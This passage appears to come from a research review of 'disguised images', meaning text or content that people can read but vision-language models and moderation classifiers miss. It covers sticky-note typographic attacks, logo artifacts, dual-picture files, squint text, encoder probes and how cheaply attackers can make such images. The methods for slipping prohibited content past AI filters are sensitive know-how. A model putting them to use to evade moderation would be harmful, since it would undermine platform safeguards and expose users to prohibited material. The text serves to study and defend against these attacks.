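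CLIP turns the picture into one vector and each possible caption into another, then picks the caption whose vector points in the most similar direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Let the caption "apple" be (1, 0) and the caption "iPod" be (0, 1), and suppose the bare apple produces the vector (0.9, 0.2). Its cosine is 0.98 with "apple" and 0.22 with "iPod". If the pasted label adds 1 to the second number and leaves the first, which stands for the fruit, unchanged, the vector becomes (0.9, 1.2). The cosines are now 0.6 with "apple" and 0.8 with "iPod", so CLIP picks "iPod".

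CLIP may still have detected the apple, since the test forced a choice from a fixed list of captions and the picture did contain the word "iPod". A longer caption on the list, such as "an apple with a label that says iPod", might have scored highest. But the weakness matters in practice, because a moderation classifier with a few fixed categories makes the same kind of forced choice.

### 1,162 photos with a sticky note

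*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a larger scale. Nine people took 1,162 photos of everyday objects with their own phones. They put a sticky note beside each object, with an unrelated English word written on it by hand, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The photos cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases, some relevant to driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

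The researchers made two more versions of every photo. In one, they covered the writing with the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. In the other, they added the word again in a printed font. Since the object, the lighting and the note stay the same, any difference in the answers must come from the writing.

They tested 99 CLIP-type encoders and a dozen VLMs. Each had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would be right half the time. Handwritten words lowered the encoders' accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and printed words lowered it by 36. The table shows the accuracy of one of these encoders and six VLMs.

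| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

CLIP's 33.9 per cent is well below the score for guessing, so the word usually outweighed the object. Both LLaVA models use CLIP's encoder but did much better, and the one with the larger language model did best. The encoder's output vectors evidently still contain enough information about the object for a strong language model to use. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave LLaVA an encoder that had resisted the notes better, but this brought no clear gain, so a model's weakness does not depend only on its encoder.

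The two-way choice makes the label look more powerful than it would often be in practice, because the question offers the written word as an answer. A VLM asked to describe the photo would probably mention a clock and a note with "taxi" written on it. GPT-4o lost less than three points here but missed nearly all the hateful words in squint text, so resistance to labels doesn't show that a model can read a disguised image.

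The encoders' ability to read seems to be part of the problem. Larger notes lowered the scores. Among encoders with the same training data, those with small patches tended to do worse. One with 32-pixel patches scored 74.7 per cent on the handwritten words, while four of the five with 14-pixel or 16-pixel patches had the lowest scores, between 61.9 and 69.2. Small patches presumably preserve more of the handwriting. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests word stickers on household objects handled by a robot, cites earlier work that traced the effect to particular components in CLIP's later layers, which pass information about written words to the vector that summarises the image. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) intervened in such components without retraining the encoders, and several VLMs then answered more questions correctly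 despite misleading text. This is better evidence than a correlation because the intervention changed the suspected cause directly.

### Logos, symbols and emoji stickers

Few, if any, published tests use an emoji or a cartoon sticker as the pasted item. The nearest evidence comes from logos and other small graphics. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) collected about 87,000 logos, symbols and scraps of text from web pictures and looked for those that pushed CLIP, the similar encoder SigLIP and the VLM LLaVA towards a particular wrong answer. The tasks included judging a person's age, whether someone was smiling, and the country where a photo was taken.

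A pasted item can also cause an error by covering something important. To rule this out, the researchers blanked out the same spot and counted a success only if the model still answered correctly. The best items succeeded in up to 90 per cent of cases. Text had the strongest effect, followed by graphics that contained text and then graphics without words. The wordless graphics that worked included red and white designs for "Japan" and brown logos for "brown hair". Describing the pasted item in the prompt reduced the success rates by up to 15 per cent, but it helped least with the wordless graphics.

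A smiling emoji could plausibly have a similar effect when a model judges the mood of a picture. The effect would probably be smaller than the figures for logos suggest, because those logos were the most effective of a very large number and nobody has selected emojis in this way. The models tested also predate those of 2026. The experiment would be easy to repeat with emojis, using the same blanked-out spot as a control.

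*SLANT* (2024) found logos that CLIP-based systems associated with harmless content. Pasting these logos onto hateful memes made the memes harder for moderation systems to detect, although people could still read them in full. By contrast, a sticker over the hateful words would hide them from people too.

Labels and word mosaics probably exploit the same tendency to give readable text too much weight. But a label is separate from the object, so the note can be covered without changing the clock. SCAM made its blank versions this way. In a mosaic, the small words form the large word, so covering them would remove it too.

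### One file, two pictures

Some image formats allow one file to give checking software a different picture from the one a viewer sees. The maker needs to know how programs open the file but does not need to know anything about the model. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial moderation services and nine VLMs with prohibited pictures in such files, and none detected any of the pictures. Each may have correctly classified the picture it received, so better perception would not have helped, but checking the picture the viewer will see might. The definition of a disguised image assumes a single image x, but these files produce two.

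### Five methods compared

With mosaics and squint text, the hidden word does reach the model. When İncidelen and colleagues put two texts in the same place, some answers contained a few correct letters of the shaded text, followed by plausible but wrong ones.

| Method | What the person sees | What the model receives | What the maker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character mosaic | A large word or shape made of small characters | The same picture | What people can read |
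| Squint text | A scene, and a word in its light and dark areas | The same picture, usually sharp and large | What people can read, at least from a distance |
| Adversarial perturbation | The original picture, perhaps with faint grain | Slightly different pixel values | The gradient of the model or of a similar one |
| Pasted label or sticker | An object and a label | The same picture | Which words or symbols attract the model's answer |
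| File with two pictures | One picture | Another picture | How different programs open the file |

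## Why people and models see different things

In a mosaic or a squint text, the hidden word is part of the picture that the model receives. The usual explanation for the models' failure is therefore about how people and models see, and it rests on three premises:

1. People can use the whole shape of a picture as well as its parts.
2. Models give fine detail more weight than the whole shape.
3. The hidden content reaches the model, but the model does not use it.

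If all three premises hold, people will read the word NO in a picture full of smileys and models will report the smileys. The first premise is well supported, the second is too broad, and the third seems about half right. The third matters most for fixing a classifier, because a better question can only help if the vision encoder passes on enough of the word for the language model to read.

### Grouping and a second look

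People see the H made of 17 smileys as a letter without noting the position of each face. They effortlessly group marks that lie close together, look alike or continue one another along a smooth line. The uprights of the H are easy to group because the faces are identical, adjacent and in a straight line. People also tend to fill gaps in outlines, which psychologists call closure, so an O made of separate smileys looks like a ring.

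The parts of a squint text have less in common. In a forest scene, a trunk and a patch of shade may share only their darkness, and each also belongs to a different object. This is probably one reason the annotators in Qu and colleagues' experiment saw only 41 per cent of the readable words at first glance.

People who cannot make out a shape can step back or squint. This removes fine detail, including edges that obscure the broad shape, but adds nothing to the picture. Peng and colleagues likewise note that a shrunken copy, which software computes from the original, cannot contain new information but may make the existing information easier for a given reader to use.

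Part of the human advantage comes from the test procedure, because a model normally receives only one version of a picture. In that experiment, the annotators also saw blurred or shrunken copies, while the models judged only the sharp originals. A second view can help models too. Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open VLM, each squint text together with a copy at an eighth of the width and height. Its score rose from 26.5 to 59.0 with no change to the model. People scored 98.6 on the same pictures, so the extra view closed a little under half of the gap.

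### A cat with elephant skin

The second premise goes back to 2018, when the standard image classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which compute features from small neighbourhoods of pixels and combine them layer by layer. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested many researchers' assumption that these networks recognised objects by shape, using pictures whose shape and texture disagreed. One picture showed a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 per cent, "indri" (a lemur) 26.4 and "black swan" 9.6, leaving about 0.1 per cent for all other classes, including every kind of cat.

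The same network learned to rely on shape when the researchers trained it on pictures with altered textures, so its design did not force it to prefer texture.

Researchers usually summarise such tests as a shape bias:

b = S / (S + T)

A model's shape bias, b, is S/(S + T), where S is the share of pictures with conflicting shape and texture for which it names the shape, and T is the share for which it names the texture. People score about 0.95. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) object in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that b can rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. For example, a model that names the shape in 30 per cent of the pictures and the texture in 60 per cent has a b of 0.33. If retraining makes it ignore most textures and T falls to 10 per cent, b rises to 0.75, although the model still recognises only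 30 per cent of the shapes.

The textures in the classic test pictures are also hard for people to identify. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports how well people agreed on what the pictures show, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People may therefore have preferred shape so strongly partly because they could not identify some of the textures. With clearer pictures, agreement rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. Convolutional networks still did modestly better with texture on these pictures, recognising on average 63 per cent of the textures and 46 per cent of the shapes.

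Most VLMs use a different kind of encoder, trained on pictures with captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compared standard encoders with ones trained with language guidance. When texture and shape conflicted, the standard encoders mostly followed texture, while the language-guided ones shifted markedly towards shape. The elephant-skinned cat is therefore poor evidence about the VLMs of 2026.

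### Sixteen pieces, two animals

Moving two smileys turns the H into an N without changing any part of the picture. Doshi and colleagues built a test from 72 pairs of this kind. For each pair, an image generator made sixteen square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Each model had to choose among nine animals and scored only if it named both pictures in a pair correctly. Random guessing would get one pair in 81 right, or 1.2 per cent.

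The researchers tested 86 vision models. The table compares four of them with their accuracy on ordinary photos from ImageNet, a standard collection.

| Model | Ordinary photos (%) | Both animals correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled photos | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 75.0 | 77.8 |

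BagNet-33 combines evidence from areas at most 33 pixels wide and cannot relate distant parts. It recognises most ordinary photos but almost none of the pairs, so the seams between pieces are not enough to identify the answer. SigLIP and the model trained on labelled photos have the same basic design and do about equally well on ordinary photos, so the large difference between their scores on the pairs must come mainly from training. The best models scored nearly as well as human participants, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second.

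To find out how DINOv2 does this, the researchers restricted which patches could exchange information. The score fell sharply when each patch could use only neighbours up to two patches away, especially when the restriction applied to the middle layers. When each patch could use only more distant patches, the score hardly changed. Recognising the animal therefore depends on information from distant parts of the picture, as recognising a large O made of smileys would.

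These results contradict the second premise as a general claim about models. The score also correlates only moderately with shape bias (r = 0.64). Training on altered textures raised shape bias considerably but made little or no difference to the score. In the last layer of EVA-CLIP, another encoder trained with captions, sharing the same pieces no longer made two pictures' representations more similar.

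Unlike a mosaic's squares of black paint, which mean little on their own, each small, legible GOOD in the test competes with the large word it helps to form, and the text-priority bias applies here.

*TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) reports far worse results with abstract patterns that resemble small mazes. The patterns fall into three classes according to their topology, the properties that survive stretching and bending, such as which parts connect. No single part of a pattern is enough to identify its class. Seven VLMs answered a multiple-choice question about each of 300 patterns from the easiest level, which uses grids of 29 by 29 squares. Their accuracy ranged from 12.0 per cent for o3 to 33.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random guessing among the five options would score 20 per cent, and always picking the same one of the three real classes would score 33.3 per cent.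 Each model gave much the same mix of answers whatever the pattern showed, so the patterns evidently had almost no influence on the answers.

Zhou and colleagues add that, within each model family, models with stronger reasoning did worse, and suggest that reasoning may distort perception. The scores are weak evidence for this. When no model uses the picture, each model's accuracy depends on which answer options it prefers, and o3 strongly preferred option A, which was never correct. There are also no human scores, and most people would probably have to trace the lines for a while. A capital H is far simpler and more familiar than these patterns, so failure on them does not imply failure on large letters.

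### Two texts in the same place

DecoyBench (İncidelen and colleagues, September 2026) directly tests fine detail against broad shading. Each of its 300 pictures overlays two texts, one sharp and one shaded, such as SORRY ROBOT over HAPPY HUMAN. The two texts have the same number of words and letters, about 17 characters on average.

Ten people typed what they could read, with two of them checking each picture. Six models did the same under two sets of instructions. The table gives the percentage of texts that each reader copied exactly. The models' figures are for the more detailed instructions, which told them that two texts overlapped and that they should ignore the lines and focus on the shading.

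| Reader | Sharp text, 512 pixels | Shaded text, 512 pixels | Sharp text, 64 pixels | Shaded text, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7 | 96.3 | 0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 0 | 0 | 98.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 0 | 0 | 98.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0 | 0 | 0 | 98.3 |

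Across both sets of instructions, the models read between 93.7 and 100 per cent of the shaded texts at 64 pixels.

People read both texts in 96.0 per cent of the large pictures, so illegible shading does not explain the models' errors. All six models read the shaded text almost perfectly in the small copies, where the sharp lines had disappeared, so they can recognise soft letters and they know the words.

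The results with the detailed instructions help rule out a third possibility, that the models saw both texts but copied only one. Given these instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned an average of 1.99 texts per large picture, up from 1.09, but the second text was usually invented, and the model never got the shaded text exactly right. Claude Sonnet 5 returned an average of 1.02 texts, so it hardly ever gave a second.

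The experiment also refines the second premise. Both texts have letters of the same size in the same place, and a thinly outlined letter is as much a whole shape as a softly shaded one, so a preference for small parts over large shapes cannot explain the result. The models seem to favour sharp edges over broad areas of light and dark when the two conflict. This fits their success with words made of seashells and failure with words made from the parts of a scene.

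İncidelen and colleagues did not test either text alone, so nobody knows whether the models could read the shading at 512 pixels without the lines. If they could not, competition between the two texts would not be the main cause. Shrinking a picture also changes its size, not only its detail. The participants had no limits on time or viewing distance, so their score of 96.3 per cent may include answers they got by stepping back. All the pictures used English text in a single style of lettering.

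### What the encoder retains

Peng and colleagues examined a model's internal processing to see how far hidden text gets. They started with their 1,076 moderation images, on which four leading models had scored between 8.3 (GPT-6 Astra) and 24.4 (Qwen3-VL-235B). The images are real cases that had caused moderation problems, so the models would probably do better on a random sample of squint text.

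The language of the text affects the ranking. All but 41 of the images contain both Chinese characters and Latin letters. On these mixed images, Claude Opus 5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both scored 33.5 on the Latin letters, but Claude scored 14.3 on the Chinese characters and Qwen scored 24.3. Qwen's higher overall score therefore does not mean it is better at seeing squint text in general.

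Commercial models do not let outsiders examine their internal vectors, so the researchers used Qwen3.5-9B for the diagnosis. Their main tool was a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts something from a model's vectors while the model itself stays fixed. If a probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information, whether or not the model uses it. The researchers averaged all the patch vectors of a picture into one vector v and fitted

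p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · v + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the picture contains hidden text, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They tested the probe on pictures it had not learned from.

The researchers used 500 pairs of synthetic scenes, one with hidden text and one without. They measured AUC, the probability that the probe rates a random picture with text above a random picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe scored between 0.956 and 0.981 at five depths in the encoder, so the encoder clearly carries a signal that something is there. Shuffling the labels lowered the score to between 0.47 and 0.52, which shows that the probe had not simply memorised its examples. The researchers made both pictures in each pair by the same process. When they used different processes, the scores rose by a few hundredths because the probe could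 partly detect how a picture had been made.

The probe was much worse at identifying the hidden character than at detecting text. Its AUC for distinguishing one character from the other nine, averaged over all ten, peaked at 0.718 for Chinese characters and 0.612 for Latin letters. So the encoder records whether text is present much more clearly than what the text is.

Averaging explains part of this weakness. Suppose a hidden letter affects 20 of 400 patches and shifts each of their vectors by 1 in some direction. The average over the whole picture shifts by only 20/400, or 0.05, and another letter with the same amount of shading shifts it by a similar amount. The researchers therefore tried averaging fewer patches:

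- With only the patches that the strokes of the character covered, the AUC was 0.774.
- With equally many random patches from the area around the text, it was 0.684.
- With an outline of the character moved to the wrong place, it was 0.649.

The moved outline tests whether the exact outline gives the character away by its shape alone. The score drops when the same outline is in the wrong place, so shape cannot be the whole explanation. Random patches from the text area also did better than the same number of random patches from the whole picture, at every depth tested. Choosing patches from the text area therefore helps, and choosing patches that follow the strokes exactly helps more.

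The merger between the encoder and the language model, another possible cause of the failure, does not destroy the text. The AUC for character identity changed by at most 0.018 across this step.

The third premise places the failure after the content has reached the model. This is right for the presence of text, but it explains at most part of the failure to read the characters, which the encoder itself seems to represent poorly. Even with the exact strokes selected, the probe was far from perfect. Retraining only the encoder raised the reading score from 26.5 to 71.1, while retraining only the language model raised it to 29.3.

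### Fine detail, tokens and contrast

Shrinking a picture makes squint text easier to read, but it changes several things at once. It removes fine texture, can reduce the number of visual tokens the language model has to process, and may make the letters stand out more. Peng and colleagues tried to separate these effects by altering the 1,076 moderation images and giving them to Qwen3.5-9B.

| Change to the image | Reading score |
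|---|---|
| None, typically about 400 tokens | 26.4 |
| Stronger local contrast | 25.9 |
| Smoother surfaces with edges kept | 32.2 |
| Only three brightness levels | 37.2 |
| Blur, with the number of tokens unchanged | about 32 to 40 |
| Middle frequencies removed | 11.2 |
| Reduction to 64 tokens | 29.2 |
| Reduction to 64 tokens and strong blur | 67.0 |

Blurring helped at every strength tested, even though the language model received the same number of tokens, so the number of tokens cannot be the whole explanation. Removing fine detail with the number of tokens fixed at 64 raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0, which is stronger evidence for this. Increasing the contrast did not help, which is evidence against the idea that the letters are too faint. Removing the middle frequencies more than halved the score, presumably because they carry much of the shape of the letters.

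The token count may still matter. Reducing it alone added about 3 points and blurring alone added at most about 14, but the two together added about 40. Some of the extra gain may come from the stronger blur in the combined test. Reducing the count to 64 tokens also removes some detail, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of token count from the effect of lost detail.

It is also unclear how far this diagnosis applies to other models. When the researchers replaced each image with a 40-by-40-pixel copy, Qwen3-VL-235B improved from 24.4 to 66.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 18.2 to 44.9, but Claude Opus 5 fell from 22.3 to 11.1 and GPT-6 Astra from 8.3 to 6.3. Shrinking the images may have destroyed part of the text, and the enlargement that follows may suit some models better than others. Still, if fine texture were the only obstacle for Claude and GPT-6 Astra, removing it should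 have helped them. Other Claude and GPT models read small copies almost perfectly in DecoyBench, but that is an easier test with large, regular English letters.

### Mistakes in seeing and mistakes in reasoning

If the error starts in the encoder, longer reasoning should help little, because the language model can reason only about the encoder's output. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found this pattern on a much broader set of tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*. In November 2026, they tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

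The 73 per cent is a share of the errors and does not measure how often models misperceive a picture. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The share also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. The result is consistent with a weakness in perception, but the questions were not about disguised images.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examines 8,573 failed attempts at visual tasks by 24 models. It attributes 53 per cent of the failures to perception, 41 per cent to inferences about things not directly visible, such as a hidden quantity, and 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80 per cent of them failed for the same reason. If this also holds for disguised images, asking several models for a second opinion would catch fewer of them than if the models made their mistakes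 independently.

### When people agree with the machine

The three premises make people and models sound more different than they are. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) ran eight experiments with 1,800 participants to test whether people could predict a classifier's strange answers. The first experiment used abstract patterns that a convolutional network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Participants saw the network's label next to a random one and guessed which was the network's. They were right 74 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be chance, and 98 per cent of them did better than chance.

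Participants might have managed that by guessing from colour alone. But 91 per cent still tended to pick the network's first choice when the alternative was its second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". In another version, participants were asked what each picture was, with 48 labels to choose from and no mention of a machine, and 90 per cent agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Participants could also often tell which wrong digit a network had read in an altered handwritten number.

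The network must therefore have used some features that people can see too. This counts against the idea that classifiers respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. It counts less strongly against the first premise, that people can use the parts as well as the whole. Someone looking at the word NO spelled out in smileys can read the word and also understand why a machine might call the picture cheerful.

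Zhou and Firestone limit their claim in two ways. They doubt that people would have come up with most of the labels unprompted, and they did not test perturbations that people can hardly see. They also distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one, but if a classifier must return a label, its output cannot show the difference.

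Under time pressure, people can make some of the same mistakes as classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave ten networks a layer that imitates the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze, then used these networks to compute perturbations. They showed the perturbed pictures to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. The perturbations were large enough to notice, up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, but did not change what an unhurried viewer would call the object.

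Participants classified the perturbed pictures less accurately than the originals. To test whether this was just because noise had degraded the pictures, the researchers also added each perturbation upside down, which keeps its strength but breaks its match with the picture. The upright perturbations caused more errors than the flipped ones, clearly for pets and vegetables but only marginally for spiders and snakes. In another test, both answer choices were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the label that the picture had been perturbed towards more than half the time, which poor picture quality alone would not explain.

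Viewers with unlimited time were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct its first impression through feedback between its visual areas. The networks they tested had no such feedback. They also suggest that unhurried people may be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations, which can't be computed from such networks. A brief glance does not hinder people equally with every kind of picture. The viewers who saw a hybrid image for only 30 milliseconds named its coarse picture, which models tend to miss.

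## Why disguised images are cheap to make and costly to catch

The main reason to expect disguised images to be easy to make is that a person can make one without knowing why models misread it. The other reasons are that the maker needs no access to the target model, common software is enough, one disguise often works on several models, and the maker loses little when an attempt fails.

### What the maker needs

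Anyone can make a character mosaic by typing letters into a grid. Squint text requires an image generator, but Qu and colleagues used one that is free to download. They did not use any detector's output to adjust their scenes, yet 14 of the 15 models they tested missed about 90 per cent or more of the readable ones. The generator comes with a safety checker, but it would have blocked only 3 per cent of the pictures.

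Perturbations usually demand more knowledge or more queries.

| Method | Knowledge of the target | Queries to the target | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation from the target's gradient | Its weights | None | One gradient or more per picture |
| Perturbation from stand-in models | Open models that respond similarly | None, but success is uncertain | Gradients through one or more models |
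| Perturbation found by search | None | Dozens to many thousands | Little apart from the queries |
| Character mosaic | None | None | Almost none |
| Squint text | None | None | One run of an image generator per attempt |

An attacker can search for a disguised image without the classifier's weights by changing a picture step by step and checking the classifier's output each time. In the most favourable case in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019), 50 queries were enough to fool a commercial image filter. Fifty queries cost little if a company sells access to its classifier, but a social network would probably notice 50 prohibited uploads from one account.

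Making a disguised image requires less knowledge of the target classifier than making a perturbation does, because the maker doesn't have to obtain the target's weights, find a suitable stand-in model or query the target unnoticed. It can take more computing, however, since the simplest perturbation needs only a single gradient, while an image generator runs a large network many times to make one picture.

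### How many attempts a picture takes

Of the 1,860 scenes that Qu and colleagues generated, 84.5 per cent were readable, so each readable scene took about 1.2 attempts. But that figure counts messages that the annotators found only in blurred or shrunken copies, and it does not require the picture to get past a classifier. If a share p of the attempts is readable and a classifier flags a share d of those, the maker needs on average

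1 / (p(1 − d))

attempts for each picture that works. The table applies this to the published counts.

| Requirement | Average attempts |
|---|---|
| People can read the message, if necessary after blurring or shrinking | 1.2 |
| The same, and Q16, the strictest of the six classifiers, passes the picture | 1.5 |
| People see the message at once | 1.8 |
| People see a hidden word at once | 2.8 |
| The same, and GPT-4o passes the picture | 2.9 |

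Even the hardest case in the table takes fewer than three attempts. The researchers had first tested several strengths of the hidden shape on one message, so a beginner might waste more pictures at first. Someone also has to look at each picture to see whether people can read it, because the generator does not measure this.

### One disguise and several detectors

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested whether disguises work on several detectors, using pictures that advertisers had posted. In 2018 they collected 4,042,698 images from the Chinese forum site Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo. Their software found 4,353 sexual advertisements that the makers had visibly distorted, for instance with heavy noise, and that at least one of four common detectors missed.

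Each detector caught between 28.5 and 39.7 per cent of these pictures, and 35.6 per cent passed all four. If the detectors' errors were independent, only about 19 per cent would have passed all four, so the detectors evidently share weaknesses. The collection probably understates the overlap, because it excludes pictures that all four caught.

Emoji mosaics carry over from one model to another much less reliably than squint text and mosaics made of words. In the 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misjudged most of the emoji mosaics and GPT-4o only a few, so a maker who tested them only on Claude would have greatly overestimated how often they would fool GPT-4o.

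A failed attempt has almost no consequences while the picture is still on the maker's computer, but after an upload it can lead to the loss of an account. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a site might ban someone after a single prohibited picture. By the end of August 2018, 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted the advertisements were gone, but only 73 of the 472 Weibo accounts were. Some advertisers used hijacked accounts, so somebody else would lose the account. Advertisers could also reuse a picture that worked, and 251 accounts posted one such picture 4,171 times.

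### Attackers who need not be subtle

Many researchers who study perturbations assume that an attacker is given a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues argue that hardly any real attackers face these limits. For each case, they ask what the attacker wants, what the attacker can choose and who will see the result.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would need to make a change that people could not detect, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but the audience will put up with a cropped picture. A spammer who hides an advertisement in an image makes the image from scratch, so nobody has an original to compare it with. A content troll, who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a site, can choose which one to start from.

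Disguised images fit this argument well. A picture that spells NO in smileys doesn't have to resemble an innocent original, and its maker wants people to notice the word.

The researchers also used pictures of handwritten digits to test a leading defence against small perturbations. When they changed the background freely and left the digit legible, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle caused an error after a median of six queries. These pictures are tiny and simple, so that figure can't be used as an estimate for a photo filter. But the result shows that a defence can resist changes too small to see and still fail on obvious ones.

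Gilmer and colleagues concede that a subtle change can give an attacker deniability or take longer to discover. They call their scenarios sketches, and a search that found no example in 2018 cannot rule out later ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that perturbations can make commercial VLMs misidentify public figures, where visible tampering might well make people suspicious. The argument still seems right for pictures that openly carry a message to their viewers.

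### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Gilmer and colleagues discuss what attackers need, and Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case that involved gradients.

A security company also gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its working detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. They report that the vast majority of these were unlike anything in its training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

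This sample could easily miss these attacks, because a successful perturbation might make the detector give a wrong answer with high confidence, which would keep the page out of the uncertain cases. The researchers end their presentation with "We cannot prove it (yet)", which is more cautious than their title.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first, so counting queries alone leaves out the attacker's time. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

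Yuan and colleagues provide better evidence about images. They searched the images they had found for ones with almost invisible changes that passed all four detectors, and found none. To test whether their software could detect such changes, they altered 200 images to evade one of the detectors. That detector missed all 200, but their software caught 196. Such images were therefore probably absent, at least from two Chinese platforms in 2018, though the software might have missed changes designed to evade it.

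Later papers have mostly repeated the claim or questioned its importance. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that watches networks for intruders, states that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and so adds no independent support. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker could run much the same search without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. Experiments with gradients can therefore reveal a weakness that real attackers could find more slowly without them.

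### Documented cases

In 2018, engineers at the security company ZeroFOX found a fake social media profile of a well-known public figure, with tiny white dots covering the face in the profile photo. They believed, but were not certain, that somebody had added the dots to get past a filter for celebrity impersonation, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Business Standard reprinted in 2019. This is weak evidence because it is only one photo and a guess about its purpose.

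In the same article, a Facebook spokesman said that people selling banned items such as drugs or guns tried to trick the company's image recognition, mostly with simple methods. After the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, people got copies of the gunman's video past Facebook's digital fingerprints by editing it slightly or filming it from a screen.

Hidden promotion in profile pictures is better documented, because the squint texts that Peng and colleagues studied came from real moderation cases. But those pictures had already caused trouble, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the practice is.

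Yuan and colleagues counted more systematically and found about one disguised advertisement per 930 images on the two Chinese platforms, and 6 among 80,000 images from popular tweets. They suggest that China's stricter rules give advertisers more reason to disguise such pictures. The Twitter search was small, and all the counts come from busy pages, where spammers have the most to gain.

### Other reasons to hide a message from software

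Some people disguise pictures to escape political censorship. WeChat, the dominant chat app in China, hides sensitive pictures from other users in the country without telling the person who posted them. The blocked pictures included a cartoon of an empty chair that symbolised the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo after his death in 2017. Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This* (2018) explains that one program looks for sensitive text in pictures on users' feeds and another compares the pictures with a blacklist.

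The researchers suspected that the text reader first converts each picture to shades of grey, so they made pictures whose words and background differed in colour but would turn the same grey. People could read the words easily, and all 150 pictures in the main test got past the filter. This disguise required some knowledge of the filter, because only one of three common conversion formulas worked for every colour. The researchers found the right one by posting pictures and checking from a second account whether they were visible after a minute. Photographs could sometimes evade the filter just by being mirrored. Citizen Lab's *How WeChat Filters Images for One Billion Users* reports that this worked for a portrait of Liu.

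Others hide text from AI models in general. The CAPTCHA puzzles that Chong tested have a similar purpose. In July 2026, Tom's Guide's *Someone created a 'Ghost Font' that humans can read but AI can't* described a font that hides messages in moving dots. If only the movement reveals the letters, people can't read a screenshot either, so the message is not a disguised image in the sense used here.

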